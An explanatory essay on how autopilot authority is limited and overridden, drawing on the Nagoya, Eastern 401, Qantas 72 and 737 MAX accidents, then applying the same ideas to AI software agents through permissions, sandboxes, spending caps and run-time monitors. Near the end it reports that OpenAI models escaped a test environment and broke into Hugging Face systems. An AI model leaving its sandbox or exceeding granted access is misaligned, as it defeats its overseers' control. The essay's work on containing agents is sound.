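Airbus originally designed the whooler to sound in automatic flight as well. When the UK's Civil Aviation Authority asked it to reduce excessive sounding in the last moments of an automatic landing, Airbus silenced the whooler whenever an autopilot was in command. The Commission believed that a continuous sound would have led the crew to notice a change or suspect a fault. That is plausible but uncertain, because a warning tone made little difference in Beringer and Harris's trim runaway.

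The aircraft manual warned against overriding the autopilot in go-around mode. But it also described override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally, and gave no criterion for when to use it. The A300-600 also had a "supervisory override" that let a pilot help the autopilot capture a radio beam by pushing on the wheel. The Commission thought this function, or the captain's experience on the Boeing 747, might have led the crew to believe they could push against the autopilot in any mode.

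Airbus advised pilots to disconnect the autopilot immediately at any sign of abnormal behaviour. If the first officer had done so as soon as the wheel felt heavy, the tailplane would have been much closer to its original position. The crew made serious mistakes, including engaging the autopilots in the wrong mode, but the Commission also criticised a design that accepted two opposing pitch inputs without warning anyone. This criticism is persuasive because other crews had already had the same problem.

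### Three earlier incidents

On 1 March 1985, an A300-600 went badly out of trim after its autopilot changed to altitude-hold mode. Airbus designed a modification, approved in France in March 1988, that disengaged the autopilot if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force (about 33 lb) in pitch. The modification did not work in go-around mode or in the last 400 feet of an automatic landing.

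The next two incidents both began with a change to go-around mode, one in an A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and the other in an A310, a smaller relative, at Moscow in February 1991. In all three incidents, the crew and the automatic system made conflicting control inputs, and the crew had to deal with a rapidly changing attitude before they understood it. In June 1993, Airbus offered a second modification, which extended the 33 lb disengagement to go-around mode above 400 feet.

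The aeroplane that crashed at Nagoya had the first modification but not the second. Airbus had classed the second as "Recommended", not "Mandatory", and China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. The airline had 18 of these computers, two in each of its six aeroplanes of this type and six spares. It had sent eight for repair in 1992, and even at that rate, modifying all 18 would have taken more than two years. From June 1993 until the crash, no computer needed repair, so the airline modified none.

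The Commission concluded that the modification would have disengaged the autopilots and prevented the abnormal trim. The aeroplane was roughly 900 feet above the ground when the autopilots engaged, well above the 400-foot limit. The conclusion also assumes that the first officer pushed with more than 33 lb. He probably did, because he pushed hard enough to move the elevator against two autopilots, and the Commission described the resistance as strong.

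Four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994) asked the FAA to require that these autopilots disconnect under a specified pilot input at any altitude and in any mode. It also asked for an adequate alert whenever the tailplane moved, whatever the source of the command. France's aviation authority, the DGAC, made the manual warnings and the modification mandatory, and gave airlines 24 months to modify the computers. A later revision of its directive requires a disengagement test every 4,000 flight hours. The FAA's directive, published in the Federal Register (1994), covered the same modification and allowed 60 days.

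The modification removed only part of the hazard. If a crew started a go-around from a low height and held the nose down while below 400 feet, the autopilot would stay on and the tailplane would still move nose-up. The Commission therefore recommended that Airbus also consider ways to prevent the autopilot from moving the tailplane against the elevator during a long override.

### The same trap in light aircraft

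Beringer and Harris retell a pilot's account of a similar event in a Beech Queen Air, a light twin. The pilot and a passenger were talking when the nose dropped. Both pulled on their control wheels, and the nose-down tendency increased. The pilot then saw the trim wheel running nose-down. Turning off the autopilot did not correct the trim, so they "unplugged the monster", probably by pulling circuit breakers. Pulling on the wheels cannot explain why the nose first dropped, but it probably made the nose-down trim worse.

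In another case, the pilot of a Bonanza told controllers that he could not turn off the autopilot and was struggling with the aeroplane. He crashed on approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about 45 minutes later. Investigators found the elevator trim fully nose-down, so holding level flight would have required a pull of about 45 lb. Beringer and Harris thought he had probably disconnected the autopilot but not corrected the trim. A trim runaway could have caused this without any override, so the case is better evidence of how hard a mistrimmed aeroplane is to fly than of what caused the mistrim.

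The NTSB has warned that when a pilot overpowers the autopilot in pitch for more than several seconds, the trim will usually move against the pilot. Current manuals contain similar warnings. In its G1000 guide for the TBM 850 and 900, which are single-engined turboprops, Garmin warns that even a small force on the pitch controls can make the trim run, and tells pilots to avoid any force on the controls while the autopilot is on. A prolonged push can drive the trim to its stop.

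The same guide tells pilots to check before flight that they can overpower the autopilot, and to note the force required. The two instructions are compatible because overpowering is a last resort for a servo that will not disengage. If pilots suspect a malfunction, the guide tells them to grip the wheel firmly, hold down the disconnect switch, retrim, and pull the circuit breakers before releasing the switch. FLYING's *Autopilot Trim* advises pilots never to overpower an engaged autopilot because, although the servo is easy to overcome, trim that has run to its stop is not.

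### Overrides that nobody noticed

A pilot can also override an autopilot by accident. This appears to have happened on Eastern 401, the L-1011 that crashed near Miami in 1972. The crew broke off a night approach because a landing-gear light had not come on, set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet, and turned their attention to the light.

The NTSB's investigation pointed to a light push on the control column, perhaps when the captain turned to speak to the flight engineer. The push cancelled altitude hold but did not switch the autopilot off. The autopilot kept holding pitch attitude, and the aeroplane slowly descended. A chime sounded when the aeroplane had lost 250 feet, but nobody reacted. The aeroplane crashed in the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

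The two autopilot computers were also mismatched. One cancelled altitude hold at about 15 lb of force on the column, and the other at about 20 lb. A push between those two forces could therefore cancel altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as active.

Aeroflot Flight 593, an A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, crashed in Siberia on 23 March 1994, about five weeks before the Nagoya accident. The captain had let his teenage son sit at the controls. After the boy had held the wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute, the autopilot stopped controlling the ailerons but continued to control the other axes. A light showed the change, but there was no audible warning like those in the Soviet aircraft the pilots were used to.

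The aeroplane rolled into a steep bank. The autopilot was still set to hold height, which takes more lift as the bank increases, and the crew lost control. All 75 people on board died. The boy had turned the wheel deliberately, but none of the pilots had intended to take over the ailerons or knew that someone needed to.

### Choosing the force

If an override takes too much force, a pilot may struggle against the autopilot for a long time without disengaging it. If it takes too little, someone may change what the autopilot is doing by leaning on the column.

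| Force in pitch | Where it applied | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 lb | One computer on Eastern 401 | Cancelled altitude hold |
| 25 lb | Some large types, outside the approach | Disengages the autopilot |
| About 33 lb | Modified A300-600 | Disengages the autopilot |
| 50 lb | Older European guidance | Upper limit for overpowering |

A threshold of 25 lb would probably have kept altitude hold engaged in the Eastern aeroplane. It would probably also have disengaged the autopilots at Nagoya, if it had applied in go-around mode. A threshold around 25 lb therefore seems a reasonable compromise in cruise.

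Choosing how much force should disengage the autopilot is harder near the ground. An accidental disengagement at 100 feet in fog could leave the pilot to land by hand without seeing the runway, which is a good reason to require more force. But a pilot who deliberately pulls on the controls at that height needs an immediate response.

On 16 November 2011, an Air France Boeing 777 was on approach to Paris when a caution appeared at about 320 feet and the first officer called for a go-around. According to AeroInside's *Air France B772 at Paris on Nov 16th 2011, continued to descend*, the captain pushed the throttles forward, which disconnected the automatic thrust. He also pulled on the control column, but not hard enough to disconnect the autopilot, so it still controlled the flight path. As the aeroplane accelerated, its nose dropped from about 1 degree above the horizon to half a degree below,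 and it kept descending.

### How the 2006 rule deals with the trade-off

The 2006 rule for large aeroplanes lets the manufacturer choose the threshold and limits the harm that can follow from a push above or below it.

If the pilot pushes hard enough to disengage the autopilot, the rule's usual limits on transients and its warning requirement apply. A push too weak to disengage it must not create a potential hazard, however long it lasts. For example, the FAA says automatic trim should not run so far against the pilot that a later disengagement causes unacceptable motion. On an A300-600 that met this standard, the first officer's push could not have driven the tailplane to its limit, even if it had never reached 33 lb.

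The disengagement warning might not have helped the Eastern crew, because their autopilot changed mode but stayed on. Another paragraph of the rule requires an indication of the current mode and of any change to a fallback mode. In its guidance, the FAA says that a mode display alone may not get a busy crew's attention, and that manufacturers should add an alert if missing the change would be dangerous. The FAA also advises a separate indication for each axis if pilots can engage the axes separately, which is relevant to the Aeroflot accident.

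To show that an override is safe, test pilots apply force to the controls in each axis in which the autopilot is meant to disengage. They repeat the test with the force building up faster each time, checking what happens when they apply the force and when they release it. They also consider the effects of speed and altitude. If the aeroplane uses several autopilots at once for landing, they test that combination too, because it may take more force to override.

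Another test checks for the danger seen in the Nagoya accident. The pilot applies a force just too weak to disengage the autopilot and checks how the trim responds. If the autopilot never disengages under force, the pilot overrides it for an extended period and then presses the disconnect button to see how sharply the aeroplane responds. Abruptly releasing the controls must also not be hazardous. To test automatic thrust, the pilot overrides the thrust levers with one hand while flying with the other.

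According to SKYbrary's *SE032*, a safety programme aimed to make new autopilots yield to significant manual force, and the revised rule and circular incorporated that aim. This is broadly right, but the circular still allows an autopilot to stay engaged when the pilot pushes on the controls. It also allows higher disengagement forces in the phases of flight where the NTSB had wanted the A300's autopilot to disconnect as it did in other phases.

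Another weakness of the circular's guidance on transients and on autopilots that stay on is that it lets a manufacturer deal with the effects of an override through "an appropriate alert and flightcrew procedure" instead of changing the design. The A300-600 already had a procedure, and the Nagoya crew did not follow it. An alert might have helped them, but they would still have had to understand it and retrim within seconds. A design that prevents the trim from running against the pilot avoids that problem.

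## When the limit is in software and not in a clutch

A slip clutch protects the pilot because the pilot and the motor pull on the same piece of metal. On most large aeroplanes they don't, because the pilot's pull only opens a valve in the elevator's hydraulic actuator. The column would otherwise feel almost slack, so designers add springs and small actuators that push back on it with a force they have chosen.

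Fly-by-wire also removes the cable. ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), an accident report from Australia's transport safety investigator, describes the system on the Airbus A330 airliner. Five computers share the work, and one acts as master. The master reads the position of the pilot's sidestick, the speed, the attitude and the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), and calculates where each control surface should go. In normal operation, these computers have full authority over the flight path.

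A sidestick against its stop sends the same signal whether the pilot pushes it with 10 lb or 50, so the pilot can override the software only if someone has programmed in a rule that makes it give way. Unlike a clutch, such a rule can take height and speed into account, but it also depends on correct sensor readings and a correct program, and a mechanic can't check it with a spring scale. Pressing the autopilot disconnect button doesn't remove the software limit, because the computers that impose it still fly the aeroplane when the autopilot is off.

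### Limits that hold and limits that yield

Designers use fly-by-wire for envelope protection, software that keeps the aeroplane within safe speeds, angles and loads. Airbus makes its main limits firm. If the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side, an A330 stops rolling at 67 degrees of bank. If the pilot holds it fully back, the computers keep the wing just short of a stall, the point at which the smooth airflow breaks down and lift falls. Boeing prefers limits the pilot can override. On the 777, the control wheel pushes back once the bank passes about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling.

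The case for firm limits is strongest when the pilot has no time to be careful. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce, without having to judge how close it is to stalling. The protection also works in the seconds when a startled pilot has not yet understood the problem.

Boeing's approach allows for emergencies that the designers did not foresee. A pilot about to hit a mountain may reasonably prefer to overstress the wing. More importantly, a limit calculated from false data is itself a malfunction, and the pilot can override it by applying more force. The weakness is that the software has to treat force as a sign of intention, and frightened people pull hard on controls without intending to stall.

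The choice therefore depends on whether pilots exceed good limits by mistake more often than computers enforce bad ones. Neither manufacturer can count the accidents its limits prevented, but at least one case of a computer enforcing a bad limit is well documented.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later and the captain took manual control. Two minutes after the first spikes, the aeroplane pitched down so sharply that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

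The flight control computers compared all three units and normally used the average angle of attack from units 1 and 2. The ATSB traced the error through these steps:

1. Unit 1's reading jumped away from the middle value of the three. The computer ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike lasted less than a second. The computer would have rejected the unit for the rest of the flight only if the error had lasted longer.
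3. After 1.2 seconds the computer took a fresh average of units 1 and 2. For that one sample, it did not check them against unit 3 or limit how fast the value could change.
4. A second spike was present at that moment. In Airbus's reconstruction, a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a correct one of 2.3 produced an average of about 26 degrees.

An angle of 26 degrees would mean that the aeroplane was stalling, so two protective functions pushed the nose down. At that point in the flight, one could move the elevator by up to 4 degrees and the other by up to 6, but the computer added their commands together, and the elevator moved 10 degrees.

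The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aeroplane's pitch. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and that time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

This case only partly supports limits that yield to the pilot. Such a limit would have let the captain's pull take effect from the start and probably reduced the 690-foot descent. But he could only react after the nose had begun to drop, and by then many of the unbelted passengers may already have been leaving their seats. A better check on the angle-of-attack data would have prevented the pitch-down, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm to provide one while keeping the firm limit.

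Other limits kept the failure from being worse. One of the two functions worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. Below 500 feet, the other activated only after 2 seconds of high readings, and the computer would reject the unit before a spike could last that long. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aeroplane lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing.

Repeated faults also reduced the system's authority. Each computer had two channels that made the same calculations and compared the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification, so both contained the flaw. The channels disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different times, but that was enough that one computer lost control of the elevators after the first pitch-down and another after the second. During the second event the system reverted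 to simpler control laws without the 4-degree function, leaving only 6 degrees.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One case in that time is a rate of about 4 in 100 million hours, which is within the range that certification guidance accepted for a "hazardous" failure, though a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

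In the Boeing 737 MAX, cables connect the control column to the elevator's hydraulic actuators, so pitch control is not fly-by-wire. An electric motor slowly moves the tailplane to trim the aeroplane. MCAS used that motor to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand.

Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of tailplane movement and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, according to a Seattle Times account of the Indonesian accident report, reposted in the pilots' forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, dates the approval of a redesign to March 2016. The redesign allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds, where the tailplane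 has to move farther to have the same effect.

A limit set in degrees allows more force as speed rises, because airloads grow with the square of the speed. A deflection of 2.5 degrees has about 2.9 times as much effect at 340 knots as at 200.

More seriously, the limit applied to each activation separately. A pilot could stop MCAS with the trim switch on the control wheel, but using the switch reset the function. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS could move the tailplane again, by up to the full amount. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, one faulty sensor caused more than 20 activations.

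The running total after several activations is:

net mistrim = sum of automatic movements − sum of the pilot's corrections

Suppose MCAS moves the tailplane 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses 2 degrees of it. After one activation, the aeroplane is half a degree out of trim, which a pilot can easily hold. After ten activations, it is 5 degrees out, although no single movement exceeded the limit and the pilot partly corrected every one. A limit on the total movement would have stopped the tailplane at 2.5 degrees.

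Messages quoted by the committee show that Boeing engineers had noticed both weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated activations, another wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", though he did not think it was a safety issue. Both accidents combined a single sensor failure with a mistrim caused by repeated activations.

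### Why pulling on the column did not help

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back against a nose-down trim movement stopped the movement, because switches at the base of the column cut off the electric trim. MCAS had to bypass those switches because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling the nose up towards a stall, when the switches would have stopped it. On the 737 MAX, the pilot's natural reaction of pulling back therefore no longer stopped MCAS from moving the tailplane.

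That left the elevator. Fortune (2018) reported from the flight data that the Lion Air pilots pulled with as much as 100 lb of force in the final seconds, 25 lb more than section 25.143 allows even with both hands. Fortune also noted that the crew had kept the aeroplane under control for about 10 minutes, whereas The Independent wrote that pilots could not overcome the nose-down force at high speed. Both accounts can be right, because the aeroplane was controllable while the pilots kept trimming the tailplane back, but pulling alone could not make up for the tailplane movement that had accumulated.

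The full remedy was to turn off the electric trim with two switches between the pilots and then turn a wheel by hand to move the tailplane. This worked on the same aircraft's previous flight, when the crew used the switches and continued on the manual wheel, according to the Indonesian findings published by AirInsight, an aviation news site. When he landed, the captain did not report the tailplane's movement or his use of the switches, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). The aeroplane took off the next morning with the same fault and a different crew.

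The manual wheel works only if the pilots are strong enough to turn it, and the force needed rises with speed. If a wheel needs 20 lb at 200 knots (an assumed figure), the same mistrim needs about 58 lb at 340 knots. Pulling on the column to hold the nose up makes the wheel even harder to turn, because it adds to the load on the screw that moves the tailplane. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the second aircraft to crash, operated the switches at high speed, when the wheel was already too hard to turn by hand, and the first officer then told the captain that manual trim was not working.

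### How the limit passed certification

US guidance since 1988 has been that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. MCAS depended on one sensor, so classifying its malfunctions as catastrophic would have forced a redesign. Boeing did not classify MCAS malfunctions as hazardous or catastrophic and assumed that crews would deal with them within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

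Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation and found the result catastrophic. According to Boeing's internal records, a typical reaction took about 4 seconds, and one slower than 10 seconds could leave the pilot unable to stop the aeroplane from overspeeding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the test result to the FAA.

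The choice of reaction time therefore determined the hazard category, which determined whether one sensor was enough. Boeing had also calculated that the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from another was beyond "extremely improbable". That may have been a fair assessment of the air data system, which had two sensors, but it did not cover MCAS, which a single false reading could activate.

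### What changed

Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA would require MCAS to use two sensors before the aircraft returned to service. Boeing had described its revised software in a 2019 statement on the Indonesian report.

| | MCAS in the accidents | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack input | One sensor | Both sensors must agree |
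| Response to a false reading | Repeated activations | One activation |
| Pilot's pull on the column | Could not stop or outweigh the accumulated movement | Can always override the maximum movement |

The limits on repetition and total movement matter most because they still work if the sensor check fails. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so MCAS has to stay off when they differ. The A330 had three, so it could reject one that disagreed with the other two, but its software still let a false value through.

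The FAA also revised its general system-safety rules for large aeroplanes, proposing the changes in 2022 and adopting them in 2024. FAA's *Control Systems—General*, the draft guidance on flight controls, places runaways of a control surface under section 25.1309. An applicant must then show that any failure preventing continued safe flight and landing is extremely improbable, meaning it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. The crew must be able to land without exceptional skill or strength.

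Two other parts of the flight-control rule concern authority. One forbids the system from hindering recovery from any attitude, including through a computer error that appears only at certain bank angles. The other covers the crew's awareness of control authority. The China Airlines captain lacked that awareness when his autopilot reached its limit in 1985.

These rules would help with a future system like MCAS only if the applicant correctly classified how severe its failure would be. Boeing's assessment went wrong at that step, and a stricter probability target can't correct an optimistic assumption about the pilot.

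### Run-time assurance

Manufacturers normally try to show before flight that control software will behave correctly. This is expensive, and for some software it may not be possible. Run-time assurance instead adds a simple monitor to the complex controller. The monitor tracks the aircraft's state in flight and switches control to a trusted fallback before recovery becomes impossible.

In FAA-sponsored work, Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, applied run-time assurance to autopilots for light aircraft because a simple two-axis autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 to install in a Cessna 182, sometimes more than the aeroplane was worth. An industry and FAA group had estimated that autopilots could halve loss-of-control accidents at night and in cloud. Under their scheme, the autopilot can be cheap and uncertified.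 The monitor, the switch and the fallback have to meet the highest standard the whole system needs, but they are much simpler to check. In the first version, the pilot is the fallback.

In an early trial on a small drone, the autopilot received unreliable position data. A monitor compared successive positions and gave control to the human pilot when the change was too large. It tripped several times per flight, and the pilot was sometimes unsure who was flying. The researchers concluded that the handover needs a prompt and aggressive alert.

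### How early the monitor must act

The monitor can't wait until the aircraft reaches the limit. Skoog and Hook show why with a simplified aeroplane that can only roll and must never bank more than 90 degrees. Its roll dies away naturally when nobody moves the controls, and a pilot who applies full opposite control stops it sooner. Their three cases combine into one formula:

highest bank = bank at handover + p/2 − 22.5 × ln(1 + (p/45) × e^(−2t))

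Here p is the roll rate at handover in degrees per second, and t is the pilot's delay in seconds. At full control the model's autopilot can sustain a roll of 45 degrees per second. At that rate, the monitor has to disconnect it by these bank angles:

| Pilot's delay | Latest bank angle for handover |
|---|---|
| None | 83° |
| 0.5 seconds | 75° |
| 1 second | 70° |
| 4 seconds | 67.5° |
| Pilot never responds | 67.5° |

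Skoog and Hook used a half-second pilot reaction time only for demonstration. With the 4 seconds assumed in certification tests, the pilot's response adds almost nothing because the roll has already stopped by itself, so the monitor might as well be designed without counting on the pilot.

This result depends on the model. A real aeroplane left in a steep bank starts to descend and accelerate, and a trim runaway doesn't die away when the autopilot disconnects. Skoog and Hook expect that realistic models will usually have no simple formula, so engineers would have to map the recoverable region by computer.

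### A monitor for a Cessna

In the same report, the company Adaptive Aerospace Group proposed a monitor for its Cessna R182, a single-engined light aeroplane. The first version would simply disconnect the autopilot. A later one would first try to correct the autopilot's commands. The company offered these limits as a starting point for discussion:

| Quantity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Bank | 30° |
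| Pitch | 15° nose-up, 5° nose-down |
| Speed, flaps and landing gear up | 80 to 160 knots |
| Load on the aeroplane | 0.75 to 1.25 g |
| Time until it would break a speed limit | Warning at 8 seconds, disconnection at 5 |

The software monitor's limits are much tighter than the 60 degrees of bank and 0 to 2 g that older guidance allows after a simulated failure. An autopilot only needs to fly gentle manoeuvres, so the monitor can act early without interfering with them.

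The monitor would also protect against a hazard that involves no fault. The certified autopilot already in the aeroplane does not measure airspeed, so if the pilot selects a climb that the engine can't sustain, the autopilot keeps raising the nose until the aeroplane stalls. The monitor would disconnect the autopilot at 80 knots, 20 knots above the stall.

The company considered two ways to disconnect the autopilot. The monitor could close the same circuit as the pilot's disconnect button, but an uncertified autopilot might not respond. Cutting the power would avoid relying on the autopilot, which the monitor is supposed to guard against, but would make it slower to re-engage.

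### Controllers that learn

Run-time assurance is attractive for controllers based on machine learning because the monitor only has to determine whether the aircraft is still in a recoverable state, not how the controller reaches a command. The worked examples in ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), a standard practice for drones, include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's controls. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) describe run-time monitoring as a way to reduce the risk from systems that traditional design methods can't adequately assure.

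NASA has also tested the approach in flight on small drones. Ancel (2024) describes a monitor that runs independently of an unassured autopilot, estimates risk during the flight, and starts a contingency manoeuvre either automatically or through the pilot. These tests show that engineers can build and fly the arrangement, but not how rarely it would fail on a passenger aircraft, where the target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours. Brat and Pai, in a report written to inform the FAA, make separate recommendations for the monitor, the backup and the way they fit together, which is sensible because a flaw in any one of these can make the others ineffective.

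### What the monitor has to know

The guarantee holds only if the monitor has correct information about the aircraft and about its own fallback.

A monitor needs measurements that the controller's fault can't corrupt. If it had read the same angle-of-attack sensor as MCAS, it would not have detected that MCAS was acting on bad data. The Qantas 72 accident shows that separate software is not enough if both programs follow the same flawed specification.

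The logic must use the limits that apply at the moment. The R182's safe minimum speed depends on its flap position, but light aircraft generally don't report that electronically. The company therefore suggested separate versions of the logic for aircraft with and without that information.

It also needs a realistic estimate of how fast the controller can make things worse and how long the fallback takes to respond. If the fallback is a pilot, that estimate depends on the disputed reaction times, and the safe region shrinks as the assumed delay grows. An automatic fallback removes the pilot's delay, but engineers then have to certify a second controller that can recover the aircraft from any state the first one may put it in.

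Finally, a software monitor has to track quantities that build up over time. The limits proposed for the R182 cover speed, attitude and acceleration, but not the position of the elevator trim. An autopilot could hold all three steady while its trim ran slowly to the stop. The monitor would detect nothing abnormal until the pitch servo could no longer hold the load, and would then disconnect the autopilot and leave the pilot with a badly mistrimmed aeroplane. A limit on trim position, or on how long the trim may run in one direction, would cover this case.

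## Can a software agent's authority be limited in the same way?

Designers could try to apply the autopilot's three safeguards to any machine that acts on a person's behalf, because none of them is specific to aeroplanes. A software agent is one such machine. It is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal someone has set. Its core is usually a large language model, a program trained to produce text.

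Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer paper. The model writes a request that names a tool, such as a shop's ordering service, and gives the details of the order. A host program carries out the request and returns the shop's reply to the model, which then writes its next request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat each request as the point where someone must decide whether the agent may act.

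### The argument in six premises

The general case for trusting a machine with limited authority has six premises:

1. Everything the machine does passes through a channel that someone can limit.
2. The limit caps the harm done before anyone intervenes.
3. The machine can still do its job within the limit.
4. A person notices the fault in time.
5. The person's means of taking over does not depend on the machine.
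6. The person can then bring matters to a safe state.

If all six premises are true, a fault does limited harm and a person can end it. A light aeroplane with a correctly set clutch nearly meets all six. The servo can act on the elevator only through the clutch, which together with the motor's speed limits the disturbance in the first few seconds, and normal flight needs only gentle movements. One false premise can be enough for an accident. The Nagoya crew switched off their autopilots but could not then bring the aeroplane to a safe state.

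Premises 1 to 3 are about the limit itself, which has to work before anyone has noticed a fault.

### Software versions of a weak servo

Each measure of an autopilot's authority has a rough counterpart in software.

| Measure | On an aircraft | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Short servo stroke | Permissions, isolated environment |
| Rate | Limit on servo speed | Maximum number of actions per hour |
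| Force | Slip clutch | Cap on each purchase, separate credentials with few rights |
| Accumulated movement | Limit on total trim movement | Total budget, credentials that expire |

Permissions determine what an agent can reach. *AC4A* (2026) describes a framework in which an application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, much as folders contain files, and works out which permissions each request needs. The user chooses which permissions to grant, and could let an agent read one calendar but not the mailbox. The framework covers both agents that call online services directly and agents that operate web pages.

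An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a real or simulated computer with few or no outside connections. The agent can change anything inside it, just as a series servo can use its whole stroke.

Force is the hardest measure to reproduce in software. On an aeroplane, it determines whether the pilot or the servo prevails when they pull in opposite directions. An online service carries out an order from any account that has the right to give it. If an agent logs in with its owner's password, the service can't tell the two apart, and the agent may be able to change the password. Giving the agent its own account, with fewer rights than the owner's, settles in advance whose orders prevail.

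Separate credentials don't stop people from using an agent to exceed their own authority. Suppose a company's agent can read every file, and a junior employee asks it to summarise the payroll. The agent's credentials are valid, but the employee has no right to the information. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should therefore check both that the agent's login is valid and that the right person authorised the particular action.

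These limits are far from universal. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found that eight limited the permissions and actions of their tools and nine had documented isolation. They found no documented safeguards against harmful actions for another nine.

The index relies on public information and developers' replies, so some agents may have safeguards that their makers don't describe. It also excludes agents built for a single field, which are easier to restrict. Even so, customers of some of these agents could not find out what limits them, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to demonstrate its autopilot's behaviour to a regulator before selling it.

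### A 50-dollar cap and a 60,000-dollar loss

The following example is invented. A company lets an agent buy office supplies for up to 50 dollars per purchase, and the shop accepts up to 200 orders an hour from one account. One evening a fault makes the agent order as fast as it can, and nobody notices for six hours. The greatest possible loss is:

loss = cap per purchase × purchases per hour × hours unnoticed

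This comes to 50 × 200 × 6 = 60,000 dollars, although every purchase was within the cap.

The formula has the same form as the one for an aeroplane's excursion. Halving the cap or the number of orders per hour would halve the loss to 30,000 dollars. Noticing the problem after three hours would also halve it, but the company can't set in advance how long noticing will take.

A total cap, which MCAS lacked, keeps the loss from growing with the time it takes someone to notice. If the agent may spend 500 dollars in all, it runs out of money after ten purchases, which takes three minutes at full speed. The loss is then 500 dollars whether someone notices after six hours or six days.

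The company still has to set up the total cap carefully:

- A cap that resets every day allows a loss of 3,500 dollars in a week.
- If 20 agents each have a 500-dollar cap, they can spend 10,000 dollars between them. The cap should apply to the account they share.
- If 50 dollars remain and ten orders arrive together, a careless system may compare all ten with the same balance and approve them all. It has to set money aside for each order before it considers the next.
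- A 50-dollar subscription that renews monthly costs 600 dollars over a year. Ten of them would use up the cap in the first month and cost 6,000 dollars in all, unless the cap also blocks the renewals.

Permissions can also add up across agents. If one agent can read customer records and pass them to another that can send email, together they can leak records that neither could leak alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how such combinations may arise across departments and security boundaries in one organisation, and proposes looking for risky ones before the agents run.

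Engineers have not solved this in general. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found two main gaps in current systems. One was enforcement while the agent is running, and the other was limits on aggregation, meaning the combined effect of individually permitted actions. Money is the easiest case because a computer can total it. Information is harder, since ten facts about a patient may each be harmless but together reveal who the patient is.

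### Does everything pass through the channel?

Software can limit an agent's authority more selectively than a slip clutch can limit an autopilot's. A language model only produces text, which changes nothing until another program or a person acts on it. The host program can therefore inspect every request and refuse any outside the agent's authority, a practice that security engineers call complete mediation. A slip clutch responds only to torque, so it transmits a wrong command as readily as a right one if the force is low enough.

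But some tools are much broader than a servo. Unlike a tool that only reads a calendar, one that runs code or operates a web browser can do almost anything the computer or website allows, so permission to use it amounts to a very large number of permissions. Administrators can write a tight policy for an ordinary program because they know what it is for. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a language model as more like "all possible programs at once", because it can perform so many functions.

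An agent's output can also take effect outside the host program. If an agent writes a program and an employee installs it on another machine, the program runs with that machine's permissions. If the agent sends an email containing a mistake, the reader may act on it. The host program approved only the file and the email, and it can't control what people do with them. An autopilot can't have indirect effects like these, except through what it displays to the pilots.

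Even an isolated environment usually needs some connections to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company then reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. It later had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining services, and they found that almost every one had weaknesses that gave limited internet access.

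A model in training had reached the internet again in late September, and OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models. When training resumed in October, the company said it would block internet access until it had adequate safeguards. An engineer can more easily check that a connection is absent than that it carries only harmless traffic. But OpenAI had believed that the environment in the September incident was cut off from the internet, so engineers also have to test that the connection is absent.

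### A limit that existed only in the instructions

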